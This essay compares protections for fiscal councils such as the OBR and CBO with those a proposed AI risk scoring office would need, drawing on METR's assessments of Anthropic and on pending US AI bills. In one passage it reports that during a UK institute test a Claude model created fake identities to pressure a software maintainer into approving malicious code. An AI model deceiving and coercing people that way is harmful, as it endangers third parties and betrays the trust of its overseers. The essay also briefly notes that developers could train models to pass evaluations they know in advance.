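Debrun and Kinda (2014) found that only well-designed councils are associated with better public finances. Beetsma and others (2018) linked independent councils in the EU to better forecasts and better compliance with budget rules. Beetsma and others (2023) found better budget results where a highly influential council produced or evaluated the economic forecast. The evidence that well-resourced, independent and visible councils improve compliance comes partly from the EU councils' own network (2023), whose members have an interest in that finding.

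Michal Horvath's earlier study of EU councils, which used data up to 2015, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of law. Horvath surveyed the councils and built an index of how effectively each could scrutinise its government. Councils with more resources scored best even when their mandates were similar. According to Fasone, the index covered a council's mandate, money, staff and access to information, but also public awareness of its work, the government's reactions and its relations with parliament. The last three items measure political support, so a high score could reflect a friendly parliament as much as a good statute. The 2023 finding by Beetsma and others has the same weakness, since a council is influential partly because ministers choose to listen to it.

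The more general problem is that countries that respect fiscal councils may also write stronger laws to protect them. Suppose that these laws have no effect on deficits. Of 40 countries, 20 have careful governments with average deficits of 2 percent of GDP, and 20 have careless ones with average deficits of 4 percent. If 16 of the careful countries and 4 of the careless ones pass a strong law, the average deficit will be 2.4 percent in countries with strong laws and 3.6 percent in the others. A researcher could mistake this 1.2-point gap for an effect of the law.

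The best way around this would be to study governments that had to create a council whether they wanted one or not. The EU came close to such a test, because its members had to put new rules on fiscal councils into effect by the end of 2013, and a council was also a condition of the financial rescues of Ireland, Greece and Spain. But seven member states still had no council at the deadline, and Slovenia repeatedly failed to appoint its council's members. The countries that complied on time were probably the more willing ones. Those under rescue programmes were cutting their deficits for other reasons, so the council's effect would be hard to isolate.

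The studies therefore neither refute nor confirm the sceptics' view, because the correlation could result from a careful political culture or from a useful law.

### The OBR's critics in 2026

Political support for the OBR has come under strain. The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the office in December 2025, after the OBR's chair resigned, and took evidence from think tanks, academics, former chairs and a minister. By then the OBR had critics on both sides of politics. Martins (2026), in *The Chancellor should be brave and reform the OBR*, noted that they included Liz Truss, who wants to abolish it, and the Trades Union Congress, which wants a root-and-branch review.

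In conclusions published on 23 September 2026, the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. It urged politicians to stop blaming the office for hard choices that result from high debt and tight budgets, and suspected that many calls for reform come from a wish for more money to spend. Its chair, Meg Hillier, argued that the forecasts matter so much because Chancellors choose to leave themselves "razor-thin margins" against their own rules.

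The Committee did propose that the OBR publish a ten-year forecast alongside the five-year one, so that governments can show the benefits of investments that take longer to pay off. The new forecast would not count towards the budget rules. The Committee also asked the government to give MPs time to debate the OBR's long-term report, which looks 50 years ahead.

In that summary of its findings, the Committee asked for a change in how politicians talk, not for stronger legal protection. Hillier said she would like to hear the new Chancellor defend the OBR "clearly and regularly". This is close to what the sceptics would recommend, but such support is fragile because a committee cannot make a Chancellor speak up for the office.

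Political support also has to survive honest criticism. The economics writer Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, replied on the day of the report that some messengers are bad at their job, and called not shooting them "a tactic rather than a principle". The government's headroom against its fiscal rules is a small difference between very large numbers five years ahead, so it changes almost at random between forecasts. Governments tend to respond by changing investment plans, because investment is easier to cut than salaries, and Davies argues that this stop-go pattern has made fiscal policy worse since 2010. Hillier's answer, that Chancellors write the rules, addresses who is to blame but not the damage to fiscal policy.

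Martins agreed with the Committee about independence but not about reform. He pointed out that the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting in 2023, and that it accepted all twelve of his recommendations without losing its independence. An office that depends on its reputation has good reason to invite that kind of review, and more reason if the sceptics are right that law protects it little without political support.

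### What a law adds

Defenders of legal safeguards can accept most of this. They reply that a law makes an attack harder and more public, though it is not meant to make one impossible.

A simple calculation shows how both views can be true. Suppose a government would gain 10 from silencing a council. It loses political support only if people notice, and it loses more if they value the council. The table shows the expected loss, assuming a quiet budget squeeze has a 5 percent chance of being noticed and an open vote to change the law has a 90 percent chance.

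| | Loss if people notice | Quiet squeeze on the budget | Open vote to change the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected council | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Little-known council | 5 | 0.25 | 4.5 |

The government holds back in only one of the four cases, when the council is respected and the law forces an open vote. Without an open vote, the government can act against even a respected council by a method that nobody sees, and if nobody would miss the council, having to vote openly does not deter the government.

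The cases fit this pattern fairly well. In Canada, the Library of Parliament could cut Kevin Page's budget as an internal matter, and the money came back once a parliamentary committee looked into it. The attempt to halve the CBO's budget in 2017 needed a recorded vote of the whole House, and failed by about three to one. Hungary's government acted openly against its council, but few voters knew of the council and the government was at the height of its popularity.

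Lenders can also deter a government from attacking its fiscal council. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, argue that councils like the OBR help to reduce government borrowing costs. If the UK owes about £3 trillion and an attack on the OBR made lenders ask for 0.1 percentage points more, the extra interest would eventually reach £3 billion a year, more than 450 times the OBR's budget. A Chancellor has to take that risk seriously whatever the law requires, as Kwasi Kwarteng found in 2022 after he announced his mini-budget without an OBR forecast. Parliament tightened the law two years later, so in that case the legal protection came after the political damage.

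Heads of fiscal councils in Hungary's region seem to want both kinds of protection. Five of them met in Budapest in autumn 2026 and blamed weak public finances mainly on a lack of political will at home, according to Portfolio.hu's *Fegyelem helyett fogadkozás* (2026). They proposed a more open public debate and stronger national councils.

Law probably matters most in a council's early years, before it has a reputation. The Dutch CPB had about four decades to establish itself before it took on the risk of costing election manifestos. Hungary's first council had less than two years to establish itself. A rule that forces a government to wait, publish its reasons and hold a separate vote would not have saved that council from a two-thirds majority. But it might give a young office enough time to find defenders if the government has a narrow majority and a few doubtful members of its own.

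## How governments and AI developers could press a risk scoring office

An AI risk scoring office would start without the reputation that protects the CBO. Its scores would upset both governments, as a fiscal council's do, and private companies that have far more money than the office.

The office would check the evidence behind the risk estimate that a developer publishes for its own systems, then publish its own score. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, already does part of this work without any legal powers. In May 2026 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the results gave little information about the overall risk, partly because of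 the sample size and the framing of the questions.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The August report also shows why an office needs to see more than the published version. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but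 a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

An AI score would also involve more judgement than a budget score. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. The CBO's director chooses assumptions within a method that other economists know. The head of an AI office would often have to choose the method too, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a score had been deliberately skewed.

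### Pressure from governments

A finance minister wants a low estimate of what a bill will cost. A government that wants its AI industry to grow, or to beat another country's, has a similar reason to want low estimates of the industry's risks. The US center that tests AI systems has already had most of the problems that fiscal councils face.

President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the President prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both new names drop "safety" and add "innovation", though a new name need not change the work.

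The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, would be acting director. Raman was still doing both jobs in November. An acting head with another full-time job has little time to defend the office.

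The center then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The reports may have stopped for a more ordinary reason, such as staff departures, but outsiders cannot tell. The OBR, by contrast, is required by law to publish its forecasts.

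Some people think working closely with the White House could bring the center more attention and money. It could use the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than a seventh of the CBO's. The OBR works closely with the Treasury, but an Act of Parliament lets it publish regardless of what the Treasury thinks, and the American center has no comparable protection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the center into law and authorize its funding.

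The UK's AI Security Institute has had an easier time. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when ministers said it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This shows how easily a government can change what such a body studies when its remit is not in statute. On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of the company's AI in public services. That gave the government a conflict of interest that the Treasury does not have with the OBR. None of this proves that ministers wanted gentler tests, and the institute has kept a budget of roughly $80 million a year.

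A government might also want some risk scores to be too high. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but a body under a government that talks of winning an AI race will struggle to persuade foreigners that it would have published the opposite result. Fiscal councils rarely have this problem, because they score only their own government.

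The simplest way for a government to avoid an unwelcome score is to leave the assessment to the industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House favored letting companies police themselves. One official said that if developers thought the situation so dire, they had every right to "throttle their models". That month President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor their compliance. Self-policing would bypass a public office for every assessment, whereas Kwasi Kwarteng bypassed the OBR for one announcement in 2022.

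### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest outside look at a developer's research so far. It examined how much AI systems are speeding up the work of building better ones. That speedup matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster leaves less time to test each one.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw unpublished data on training, computing power and headcount, and benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual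 requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If so, the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

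The public evidence for the figure of two comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. METR used a version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

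METR also could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed that evidence. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material.

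The redactions matter because the published benchmark results alone are consistent with Anthropic having barely sped up (a factor of 1.1) or having nearly tripled its pace (2.9). METR's judgement that the answer is about two rests partly on evidence it cannot publish. News reports mostly carried the central figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described development as happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's, which was about well-specified tasks.

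Anthropic's reason for the redactions could be sincere, because if the details would help rivals to speed up, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. But Anthropic decided for itself what would help rivals, and the deletions would have been the same whether its reason was honest or self-serving.

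METR had bargained for one protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Readers therefore know where the gaps are. Canada's budget office did something similar by posting departments' refusal letters on its website.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let legislators see the evidence, but the public might still not see it.

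### Why a private company is harder to score than a ministry

Anthropic cooperated with METR more than the law required. A less willing developer could press a risk scoring office in several ways, including some that a finance ministry could not use against a fiscal council.

| | Finance ministry | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Why it hands over data | The law requires it | Mostly because it has agreed to |
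| Can it remove evidence from the report? | Generally not | Yes, if the access terms allow it |
| Can it hire the office's staff? | Yes, at similar pay | Yes, at much higher pay |
| Would it sue the office? | Hardly ever | Quite possibly |
| Can it dismiss the head or cut the budget? | Often, within legal limits | Only by lobbying the government |

Control of access is the strongest of these pressures. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such arrangements to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is a fair description of METR's powers, but it does not show that METR's findings are wrong,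 and a few of them have embarrassed the company.

METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, a concern similar to a fiscal council head's worry about reappointment.

Access terms also let a developer influence what an evaluator studies. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A developer can restrict an evaluator's work by declining a request, whereas Canada's government needed a bill when it tried to restrict its budget officer's work plan in 2017, and the officer could publicly oppose that bill.

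Voluntary access can distort the overall picture even if every score is honest. If five developers have true risk scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and those that expect a score above 3 refuse to take part, the published average will be 2 instead of 4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did join a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Companies may therefore be more open about whether their models misbehave than about how they build them, since their commercial secrets are mostly about the latter.

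A developer that knows the test in advance can also train its model to pass. Legislators do something similar when they write a tax cut to expire early so that it costs less in the CBO's ten-year window. Anyone can read the expiry date in the bill, but outsiders have no similar way to tell that a model was trained on the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind's staff wrote that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the problem has at least a partial technical solution.

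### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But it accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and Anthropic supplied some for the November assessment. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has other resources. Still, its research would cost more without free tokens, and a developer could withdraw them without a budget vote.

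The rule on donations does not obviously cover investors. A donor who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in that developer's scores, even without working there. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest.

Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but the company being assessed wrote them and also decides which evaluators get access.

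From January 2028, an Illinois law will instead require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance from auditors they choose. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to another agency. A public office would avoid this source of pressure if developers could not choose or change who scored them.

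### Staff, secrets and lawsuits

Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them work for the developers or used to. One member of METR's team on the Anthropic assessment had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The offer may have been innocent, but an office could still lose its best analysts this way, and those who stay might avoid offending a future employer.

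Friendships and marriages between evaluators and AI company staff cause trouble too. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. Developers and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right about the expertise, but some White House officials already see existing evaluators as too close to the companies. A politician who disliked a score could use these ties to dismiss it, as members of Congress used the CBO's forecasting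 errors in 2017.

Confidentiality protects developers, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who can challenge the analysis. At the strictest of METR's six confidentiality levels, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). METR also reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but a serious leak would give every developer a good reason to end METR's access.

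The law on secrets is stricter for a public office. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. A developer's lawyers would not need to win a case, because a letter calling one paragraph of a draft a trade secret might be enough to make a cautious official delete it. A lawsuit would do more harm, since a case that cost $3 million to defend would use up nearly a third of the American center's annual budget. Fiscal councils have little experience of this kind of legal pressure. In their best-known court cases, in Canada and Spain, the councils themselves went to court to get data.

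### When a score moves a share price

A score could also move the share price of a listed developer. If a bad score cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 2 percent, its owners would lose $20 billion, or 2,000 times the American center's yearly budget. Managers who own shares would lose money too, and they could rationally spend a great deal on disputing the score, delaying it or getting a better one.

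Fiscal councils face part of this problem, because a budget forecast can move the price of government bonds. That is one reason the early release of the OBR's report in November 2025 was so serious. Unlike a Chancellor, a developer's managers own stakes in the organisation being scored, and if the company checks a draft for secrets, they will learn the score before investors do. They could then time announcements around it. The office's staff would also know the score early, and a single trade on that knowledge by one of them could ruin the office's reputation.

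Rival developers would also have an interest in the scores. A company might welcome a strong office that gave its competitors poor scores, or a weak one whose approval it could advertise. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, for reasons that could be public-spirited, commercial or both.

An office that runs its own tests can also give its opponents a legitimate complaint if a test goes wrong. During a test by the UK institute in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The OBR lost its chair after a mistake with a website, despite fifteen years of goodwill. A new office would have less goodwill to protect it if one of its tests harmed a stranger, and a developer expecting a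 bad score would have a strong incentive to keep the story in the news.

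## Which safeguards a risk scoring office would need most

Three bills before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would set up an AI version of the CBO, but their sponsors had to decide who tests the models, who pays the testers and who can overrule them. Those choices determine how easily someone can distort a score.

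*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave the testing to independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check developers' safety work.

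### What to protect first

Compulsory access to developers' evidence has public supporters. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter asking the Senate to require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside every AI company, backed by law.

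The other safeguards protect an office's freedom to publish its findings, but without access to evidence it would have little to publish. METR could not have settled on a figure for Anthropic from the public benchmarks alone. But access is not enough if the office answers to a minister, who could let it read all of a developer's documents and then stop it from publishing its findings.

The case for making a protected head the first safeguard is extrapolated from fiscal councils. It is stronger for AI, because the head would often have to choose the method as well as the assumptions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July version of that bill gives nearly all its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint alone. The President nominates all the other under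 secretaries of commerce, and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes the difference to a drafting quirk, since an earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of the government's AI testing center, whom the Secretary also appoints.

Funding is the larger concern in the same post. The June draft of the bill authorized $100 million a year for the testing center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July text contained neither provision.

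The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that shows why capacity matters. The center would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. If developers released 20 models a year and the center could finish 15 evaluations in time, five models would be released without its evaluation. If a one-third budget cut reduced the 15 evaluations to 10, that number would double, even with no change to the center's head, standards or right of access.

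More money would not solve every problem. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, which any serious public office could afford, but a bigger budget would not have let METR finish the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped midway.

Another safeguard is to keep scoring separate from licensing, as the CBO does by producing estimates and leaving decisions to Congress. If a score automatically decides whether a company may sell its product, the company and any minister who supports it will put their effort into changing the score. The United States also has a legal reason for the separation. After *Bowsher* and *Slaughter*, an office can probably have a head whom the President cannot fire only if the office does not carry out the law.

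The FRONTIER Act mixes the two jobs in a less obvious way. Its verifiers would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a deadly attack. An office that followed the CBO's no-recommendations norm would only estimate the chance of the attack.

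Separating scoring from the power to block a release weakens the office's hold on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology treats the evaluator's inability to block a release as a limit on the proposal's effectiveness, and a developer may feel free to ignore a score that carries no consequences.

Others favor several rival scorers. Fathom, which supports independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. A minister who captured one scorer would still not control the rest, and in a field without settled methods, the scorers may catch each other's mistakes.

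The score depends a lot on who picks the verifier. Suppose five honest verifiers would put the yearly risk from the same model at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent. A developer that can guess who is lenient will hire the one whose estimate is 2 percent. If a public body draws the verifier by lot, the score will average 5 percent over many draws. If all five publish, the median is 5 percent, and if a minister persuaded two of them to report zero, the median would fall no lower than the lowest of the other three scores.

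### Who appoints, who pays and who sees what

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how such a market would work. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan has since revised the bill and released a summary of the new version on 19 November, so some of these details may have changed. The table compares the two main actors in the July text with the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises on general-purpose AI under the AI Act of 2024.

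| | FRONTIER's Under Secretary | FRONTIER's licensed verifiers | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Commerce Secretary | The developer, from a licensed list | European Commission |
| Who can dismiss | The bill sets no limits, so presumably the Secretary | The Under Secretary can revoke a licence, and nothing in the verification rules stops a developer from switching | The Act leaves this to the Commission's detailed rules |
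| Who pays | Congress, plus fees that cover only a register of developers | The developer | The Commission, with possible fees from member states that ask for help |
| Access to evidence | Unredacted reports and supporting material on request | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as "reasonably necessary" | Has to ask the Commission, which may request information from a developer |
| Conflicts of interest | No specific rules in the definition that creates the post | Left mostly to the Under Secretary's regulations | Independence from AI providers and a public declaration of interests |
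| Later jobs with developers | No waiting period in that definition | No waiting period in the verification rules | No waiting period in the article that creates the panel |

The FRONTIER text has some good protections against developers. The verifier must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft before the government sees it. The report must describe any material limit on the verifier's access. The developer can redact trade secrets from the public version but must justify each redaction, and the Under Secretary can review any that officials consider too broad. In METR's case, Anthropic made the final decision on redactions.

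A large developer also has to commission a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. The bill bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and any payment that depends on the result. It does not repeat these bans for the verifiers, who have the more important job of judging whether the plan is good enough. Instead, it tells the Under Secretary to write their conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days. Unless those rules forbid it, a partner who signs a developer's assessment could go to work for that developer a month later.

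The main outside check would be a yearly report by the Comptroller General on whether verifiers are still independent of the AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, takes this as a sign that Congress remembers the lessons from finance. But if the Senate confirms Eric Ueland as Comptroller General, a White House budget official would run that check. He might do it well, but the bill relies on an office whose own independence is in dispute to guarantee the independence of others.

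A government could pressure the system through one official. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an Under Secretary who writes the rules, receives the incident reports, and licenses and oversees the verifiers. The Under Secretary could get the same result as altering a score by changing the rules for producing scores.

The SAFE AI Act is firmer with developers. It would let government staff test models before companies use them internally or release them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says she wants safety never to depend on "a company's promise". But government staff would test against standards that the government sets, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. That is a lot of power for a department whose main business is promoting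 American industry. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so they have time to add protections against the government.

The EU comes closest to separating scoring from deciding. Its expert panel can send a formal alert about a dangerous model to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission decides what to do. The experts may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission chooses them for renewable two-year terms and controls their access to developers' documents, so it could still keep the panel from raising concerns.

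State proposals have mostly let developers choose who checks them. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the attorney general designate private verifiers, from whom developers could have sought a certificate giving them some protection in lawsuits. Under this scheme, a strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one. The Illinois audits due to begin in 2028 have a similar weakness, since developers choose the auditors. A White House plan also has this weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

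### The safeguards against each pressure

The ratings below are judgements. The columns on ministers draw on the fiscal councils' record, but the evidence for those on developers is much thinner. "Worse" means that a safeguard probably adds to the pressure.

| Safeguard | Minister leans on the head | Minister cuts the money | Minister buries the score | Developer withholds evidence | Developer picks or courts its scorer | Developer sues |
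|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent veto and removal for cause | Strong | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Fixed publication dates and a published method | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Some | Worse |
| Multi-year funding from taxes | Little | Strong | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Right of access with heavy penalties | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Little | Worse |
| Scoring apart from licensing | Some | Little | Little | Worse | Some | Strong |
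| Several scorers, drawn by lot | Some | Some | Some | Little | Strong | Little |
| Several scorers, chosen by developers | Some | Some | Some | Little | Worse | Little |
| Limits on shareholdings and later jobs | Little | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Little |

Several of the "worse" entries are side effects of effective powers. A developer has more reason to sue an office that can force it to open its files, and the more the office publishes, the more a lawyer can claim as trade secrets. Separating scoring from licensing instead leaves the office with less power. A licensing body can delay a release until it receives the evidence, but an office that only scores has to wait for the evidence or publish without it.

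### A minister who wants a lower number

Suppose the law requires an AI risk scoring office to publish a score before a minister decides whether a new model may go on sale. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must be more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The office estimates in its draft that the chance of such an incident is 3 percent a year. The minister, who has told reporters to expect less than 1 percent, calls the head of the office.

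The earlier calculation about dismissal assumed a loss of 100 for losing the job, 50 for being caught shading a score, and a 10 percent chance of being caught. If those figures stay the same but an honest score brings a 40 percent chance of dismissal, the head of the office expects to lose 40 by being honest and 5 by shading.

| | Expected loss from honesty | Expected loss from shading |
|---|---|---|
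| No safeguards | 40 | 5 |
| Consent veto cuts the chance of dismissal to 5 percent | 5 | 5 |
| Published method raises the chance of detection to 60 percent | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 5 | 30 |

With these numbers, neither safeguard is enough alone, but the two together make honesty clearly the safer choice. The numbers are invented, though the pattern holds for many other figures.

A minister who cannot influence the head of the office will try something else, such as delaying the report until after the decision. A fixed publication date makes that delay conspicuous. The minister may also ask a friendlier body for a second opinion, which is legitimate if both scores are public. Or the minister can accept the 3 percent score and approve the model anyway, on the grounds that its benefits are worth the risk. The safeguards should leave that option open, since elected politicians ought to make the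 decision and voters can then judge it against the office's score.

The July FRONTIER text would leave the minister in a much stronger position. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. To stop a model, the Secretary must make a written finding with reasons. The rules on findings do not cover a decision to do nothing, which is what a minister who wanted a low risk score would choose.

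The publication deadline also helps the Secretary. A developer has 30 days after receiving a verifier's report to publish the redacted version. If the Secretary let the model stay on the market on day 5, the public might not learn of the verifier's doubts until day 30.

The bill's grounds for revoking a licence are another risk. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete. That rule makes sense in a fast-moving field, but an official could claim that almost any verifier's methods were obsolete, much as a Chancellor could call an OBR chair "unfit". The Chancellor would need the Treasury Committee's agreement to dismiss the chair, whereas the FRONTIER Act's expert panels on licences would only advise.

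### A developer that withholds the key evidence

Now suppose the minister is honest but the developer is not. The public evidence about a model is consistent with a yearly risk of 1 to 9 percent. The developer has run an internal test that points to 8 percent, and it keeps the result secret.

The office's first difficulty is that it may not know the test exists, just as the OBR did not know of the Treasury's spending pressures in 2024. A right of access therefore needs to be paired with a duty on developers to volunteer information. The FRONTIER Act partly creates such a duty. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the larger ones must regularly send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from models they use internally. But a worrying test result may not count as an incident, and a summary can leave it out.

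Employees are the best remaining source of information. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes strong whistleblower protections in the June draft, including double back pay with interest and a ban on companies making staff sign these rights away. The July text dropped these protections, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

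Once the office knows about the test, it can demand the result, so the penalty for refusing matters. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. Its verification rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For the smallest of them, the maximum fine would take more than a fifth of its revenue for as long as it refused. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, it would take 0.7 percent, which a developer in a hurry might well pay. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for refusing a request for information. For the same company, that is up to $1.5 billion, or about four years of the maximum American daily fine.

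Industry has resisted even the American version. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported pushback against the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the June draft.

Fines also need somebody willing to impose them. Under the July text, the verifier cannot sue, but it can refer a violation to the US Attorney General, who serves the President, or to any state attorney general who has signed up to receive its reports. State enforcement is useful if the federal government favors the developer. But a state cannot sue over a violation while a federal case on it is under way, so an Attorney General friendly to the developer could file first and settle cheaply.

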